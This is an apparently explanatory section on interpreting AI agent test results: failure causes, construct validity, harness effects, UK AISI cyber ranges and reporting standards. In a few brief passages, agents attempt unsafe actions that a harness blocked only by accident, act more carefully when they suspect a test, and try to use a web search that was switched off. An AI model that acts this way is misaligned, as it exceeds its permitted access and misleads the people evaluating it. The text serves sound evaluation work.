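The warehouse tester now has a success rate for each variant and a Δ for each pair of variants. These results usually support narrower claims than "this agent is good at office work" or "this model can't use SSH", and how much narrower depends on the kind of result.

### Successes and failures

A success shows that the bundle can do the task under the conditions of that trial, as long as the grader was right and the agent neither guessed nor found a leaked answer. It does not show how often the bundle would succeed again, and it is not evidence of skills the trial did not require. An agent that succeeds in variant S can connect with a key that already works, read a notice and edit one line on a remote machine. It may be unable to replace a rejected key or copy files between machines.

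A failure is harder to interpret, because it can have at least five causes:

| Cause | Example in the warehouse | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The agent reads the notice but enters another price list | Run the same model in other harnesses and with higher limits |
| Harness | The harness shortens the SSH output and removes the file name | Compare the tool's output with what reached the model |
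| Budget | Time runs out just before the agent posts the total | Raise the limit |
| Refusal | The model declines to use the SSH key, or the provider's filter stops the trial | Count these trials separately |
| Defect | The orders API rejects a correct token | Run the reference solution in the same copy |

Hundreds of failures can depend on how the model is configured. In one task from KAMI, Roig's benchmark of office work, an agent reads a file of customer records and reports the number of customers and their average age. Qwen3 14B succeeded in one of 240 trials with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on and a context window four times as large, it succeeded in 154 of 240. On a task about creating folders and files, the same change cut its successes from 230 to 144.

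Small samples leave more uncertainty about an agent's success rate. If an agent fails all *n* trials of a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the 95% confidence level. For 20 trials, this limit is 14%.

Sorting failures by cause helps, but the categories overlap. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven agent benchmarks in a common harness and used language models to help classify the failures of four models. "Reasoning deficit" was the largest category for three of them, accounting for 49% to 72% of their failures. GPT-5-mini ran out of steps in 32% of its failures, some of which might have been successes with a higher limit. But an agent can also run out of steps because it reasons badly, so the cause can't be determined from the label alone.

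In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read the records of 900 KAMI trials by three models and found four common failure patterns. The agents guessed the structure of a database instead of looking it up, replaced a missing item with a similar one, let irrelevant data mislead them, or broke down into malformed calls and loops. They had at most 20 rounds, with one tool call per round. In the task with many folders and files, a few failed calls could use up the rounds the agent needed to finish. A reader who saw only the final score could not tell whether the agent had recovered poorly from errors or had too few rounds.

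### Differences and their absence

If the agent succeeds 10 points less often in S than in H, this bundle is sensitive to the location of the notice in these tasks. It can still use SSH, since it succeeds 60% of the time in S. Another bundle, or the same bundle in another environment, may react differently. In the MICA comparison, for example, Qwen3-14B did far worse with MCP than with commands in one environment and slightly better in another.

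An agent with a smaller Δ is not necessarily more competent. A bundle that succeeds 20% of the time in both variants has a Δ of zero, but one whose success rate falls from 70% to 60% is far more useful.

When two variants show no difference, the cause may be a ceiling or a floor. At a ceiling, the agent succeeds so often that an obstacle has little room to lower its score, and at a floor it fails so often that it has few successes to lose. Suppose that the remote shell halves the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure:

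| Success in H | Success in S | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | −2 points |
| 50% | 33% | −17 points |
| 2% | 1% | −1 point |

The obstacle is equally large by this measure in all three rows, but a tester would probably notice it only in the second. In KAMI, Qwen3 14B and Llama 4 Maverick each succeeded in all 240 trials of one database task, while Qwen3 14B without reasoning failed all 240 trials of a task with four data files. With results like these, a tester could not tell whether a change made the task harder for the model. The tester can find such tasks in a pilot study and then make them harder or easier in every variant.

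The third possibility is that the study had too few trials, which a wide confidence interval would reveal.

### Construct validity

A carefully controlled test can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. It matters most when the thing being measured is abstract, like "reasoning" or "skill with remote machines".

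Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. For each one, they asked what phenomenon it was meant to measure, which tasks stood for the phenomenon, how the benchmark scored them and what its authors claimed:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
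| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were open to dispute. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review ends in 2024, so it does not cover the newest agent benchmarks.

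One of its examples is a maths exam that people take without a calculator. The examiners choose easy numbers, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger ones. The warehouse has a similar weakness because its notice is one clear sentence in a known place, whereas on a real server an agent might find three conflicting notes in old folders. Calling the difference between H and S "SSH skill" would therefore claim too much.

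Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the other skills a task requires. The warehouse tester could run one test in which the agent only reads the notice over SSH, and another in which it only edits the settings. If the agent reads the notice correctly 98% of the time but completes the whole job only 60% of the time, reading remote files is not its main problem.

### What agent tests add to cheaper ones

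If simple questions could predict how agents perform, testers could avoid building most of these environments. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried this with 14 models. They began with questions from 19 benchmarks that need no agent environment, such as maths problems, visual puzzles and short programming tasks. For each of four agent benchmarks, their method selects 100 questions on which the models' results best track their agent scores. It then fits a weight *w* to each question, and a model's predicted agent score is:

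Σ *w*(*j*) × *x*(*j*)

Here *x*(*j*) is the model's result on question *j*. To test the method, the researchers left out one model at a time, selected the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score:

| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that require browsing and tools) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
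| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software faults with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

The questions cost less than 1% as much as the full agent tests, which makes them good value for choosing which models to test further. The results also suggest that much of the difference between models on agent benchmarks comes from general abilities that simpler tests already measure.

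But the questions may predict a score without measuring the same skill. Of the 100 questions selected to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 involve understanding images, although the benchmark's tasks contain only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models especially well. A model that improved only at visual puzzles would get a higher predicted score without becoming better at repairing software.

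None of the four benchmarks tests work across several services, so the study does not show how well inexpensive questions would predict success in the warehouse. All the agent scores come from one harness, OpenHands. The method's inputs describe only the model, so it would make the same prediction for any harness, even though switching harnesses can change which of two models scores higher. A predicted average also cannot show which service causes the failures, so finding that out requires running variants of the environment.

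A tester can estimate how much difficulty comes from combining the services by testing each stage separately. If the separate results imply an 81% success rate for the whole task, as in the earlier example of four independent stages, but the agent succeeds only 65% of the time, the 16-point gap may come from carrying information between services or from the longer context.

### Whether scores carry over to another setup

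The common harness in Zhu and colleagues' study shows how much a score can depend on its surroundings. They kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria but replaced its prompts, tool format and control program. Some scores rose and others fell:

| Benchmark | Model | Published score | Common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
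| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook GPT-4o. The database score rose mainly because the common harness accepts structured tool calls, while the original one often failed to parse the model's text. But the comparison uses scores from earlier publications, so other settings or the hosted models themselves may also have changed, and the shifts can't be attributed to the harness alone.

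The researchers also compared live web access with stored pages in the common harness:

| Benchmark | Model | Live | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| BFCL, web search | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench, research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench, research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the gap between the live-web and stored-page results as the effect of an unstable web. Some live pages had disappeared, blocked the agent or returned mostly advertising, but the stored collection also made the right evidence easier to find, because the researchers built it from the benchmarks' own reference sources and checked it by hand. Qwen3-30B-A3B processed 126,900 tokens per task on the live web and only 16,900 with stored pages. An agent that does well with the stored pages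 can use good evidence once it has it, but may still struggle to find it online.

A company needs to know whether a benchmark score carries over to its own work. Roig, who works for the company behind KAMI, argues that scores on standard benchmarks often don't, because these benchmarks measure something different from the routine work with files and databases that businesses want agents to do. Roig calls this gap "agentic disconnect". For example, Llama 3.1 70B scores 15% on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, which puts it near the bottom, but 73.4% on KAMI. Across the 18 model configurations with published scores on both benchmarks, the rank correlation is only about 0.06, so a model's rank on τ²-bench barely predicts its rank on KAMI.

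KAMI and τ²-bench give different results, but this does not show that KAMI is the better guide to a company's work, because the paper does not compare KAMI scores with agents' results in real companies. The τ²-bench scores also come from another organisation's setup, and a change of setup alone can move scores by 35 points.

KAMI's averages also depend heavily on a few tasks. Without reasoning, Qwen3 14B succeeded in two of 1,440 trials on six of the 19 task templates, which lowered its average by almost 32 points. Three of the six involve data files and require the model to infer that it should run a Python program. A company that doesn't use such files might rank the models quite differently.

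Reasoning settings also affect one of the paper's main examples. Roig writes that none of the original Qwen3 models beat the older Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 71.1%. But Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 72.7% with reasoning on, and the largest original Qwen3 model ran only with reasoning off. Given the disconnect, it is sensible for a company to choose a few candidates using public benchmarks and then test them on its own tasks.

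The low correlation is also compatible with the success of the 100 selected questions, because Song and colleagues chose them to predict a particular target, whereas nobody designed τ²-bench to predict KAMI.

A harness may carry over no better than a score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* introduces EnvTraverse, a framework for running the same agent in different environments. One of them is ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. Scores there combine completing levels with using few actions:

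| Agent | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| The same, with an instruction to stop and report difficulties | 34.9% | 91.0% |
| The same, with a script that restarts lost games | 45.9% | 93.3% |
| Agent built for ARC-AGI-3 | 53.2% | 97.9% |

The instruction to stop and report also raised most scores in a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, it changed scores by −1.5 to +2.3 points, with no consistent direction. A harness that improves an agent in one unfamiliar environment may therefore do little in another.

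The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart a lost game. Moving that decision to a script still helped, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the agent lacked information. Some of the improvement may come from extra computing, since the specialised agent cost almost seven times as much as the general one with GPT-5.5. More experience does not always help either. Practising on seven tutorial mazes lowered GPT-5.5's scores on the next maze by 2.4 to 8.5 points.

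### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The institute's cyber ranges are the fullest example of a test across several machines. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent tries to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The institute had previously relied on separate puzzles called "capture the flag" challenges. Each hides a string on a vulnerable server, and the agent passes if it returns the string. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why such puzzles were no longer enough:

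- They mostly use Linux servers, while company networks also contain Windows and other systems.
- Finding a string doesn't show that the agent could cause a real effect, such as changing how a system operates.
- They have at most a few containers, which can all reach each other, so the agent has little to explore and few false leads to reject.
- They rarely monitor the agent, so it has no reason to avoid detection.

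UK AISI built networks of virtual machines with firewalls between them. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines across four parts of a company network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In May 2026, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed this range, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. It was the first model to complete both, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In August, The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed "The Last Ones". This probably refers to the average number of steps completed across attempts, so it does not conflict with the full completions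 in May.

Completing the range shows more than solving 32 separate puzzles would. If every step had the same independent chance of success and the agent could not retry, that chance would have to be 98.4% for the agent to finish 60% of its attempts. At 95%, it would finish only 19%. Mythos Preview must therefore have been very reliable at each step or able to recover from mistakes, and probably both. The success rate is uncertain, because six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

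The conditions still made the attack easier than many real ones. The agent began with access to the network, so the test did not measure whether it could break in. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, although Ghanem had planned for realistic monitoring. UK AISI adds that the agent was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. For these reasons, UK AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

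Failures on the ranges are ambiguous too. The Decoder notes that the tests can't show whether a model lacks security skills or can't sustain a plan through a long attack. A tester could separate these two causes by starting the agent at later steps. If it completes those steps from a fresh start but fails when it reaches them on its own, the length of the attack is more likely the problem.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders and warns that agents may soon complete undefended ranges routinely. Those ranges could then no longer distinguish the strongest models. UK AISI plans to build defended ranges. Running the same range with and without defenders would be the most informative comparison, because Δ would then measure how much the defence reduces an agent's success.

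### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

The range results are mainly about what an agent can do. One genuine success shows that a task is possible, so a tester testing for this should allow generous limits, several harnesses and many attempts. If an agent has a 2% chance of solving a task, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which the best scores came from answers that the models were unlikely to give, so the models could do the tasks but would usually fail them.

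A tester who wants to learn what an agent tends to do has to use ordinary settings and report how often each behaviour occurs. In variant E, for example, an agent may be able to check the recorded total after a 504 error but usually post again immediately. A company should worry about the second post even if the agent checks correctly when told to.

Ghanem describes sessions in which an expert gives an agent hints during a difficult security task. If the agent succeeds after three hints, the session shows what it lacked and how close it was to succeeding, but not how often it would succeed alone.

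Confusing ability with tendency can make an agent look safe when it has tried to act unsafely and failed. Zhu and colleagues ran a safety benchmark in its original harness and in their common one. The share of Llama-3.1-70B's interactions scored as safe fell from 31.2% in the original harness to 21.0% in the common one, and Qwen2.5-72B's share fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. The records suggest that the original harness had blocked some unsafe actions the agents attempted, because it failed to read their tool calls. Evaluation awareness can also hide a tendency if an agent behaves more carefully when it thinks it is being tested.

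### What a report has to state

Readers can judge a claim about competence only if they know how the test produced it. A report on a multi-service test should contain at least these facts:

| Fact | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| The claim, and which changes count as part of the factor | Whether the test measured what the title promises |
| Exact versions of the model and harness, including reasoning settings and prompts | Which bundle the result applies to |
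| How the testers chose the tasks, and which services were real, replicas or mocks | How far the result may apply to other work |
| Limits on time, steps, context and computing resources | Whether failures could come from the budget |
| Network access, permissions, injected faults and human help | Under which conditions the agent succeeded |
| The manifest differences and the results of the manipulation checks | Whether the variants differed as planned |
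| The grader's rules and its results on known right and wrong solutions | Whether the recorded successes are real |
| Tasks, trials, success rates and Δ with its confidence interval | How much of the difference could be chance |
| Failures by cause, refusals, reruns and excluded trials | Whether the selection of trials changed the result |
| Dates, and signs that the agent suspected a test | Whether a changing service or the agent's suspicion could matter |

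The reported test settings have to match the results. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, state a limit of 20 steps per agent, but GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 27 steps in a card game. Readers cannot tell which limit applied to that game, even though the study counts running out of steps as a category of failure.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* is a good model for reporting exclusions. In 15 of 8,424 task runs, agents tried to use a web search that should have been off. The paper lists and excludes all five groups of runs that contained these attempts, whether or not a search had worked. When a technical failure stopped a group from finishing, the researcher repeated the entire group. Agents spend longer on difficult tasks, so they are more likely to be interrupted during them. Repeating only the interrupted runs would give the agent extra chances on its hardest tasks and could raise its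 score.

Bean and colleagues suggest publishing their checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item the testers skipped. The main claim can still be short. For the warehouse, it would name the model and harness and then read: "On 40 invented tasks, with 20 trials per task and variant, this bundle succeeded in 70% of trials when the wiki held the notice and 60% when the batch host held it, a difference of −10 points (95% interval −15.6 to −4.4)."
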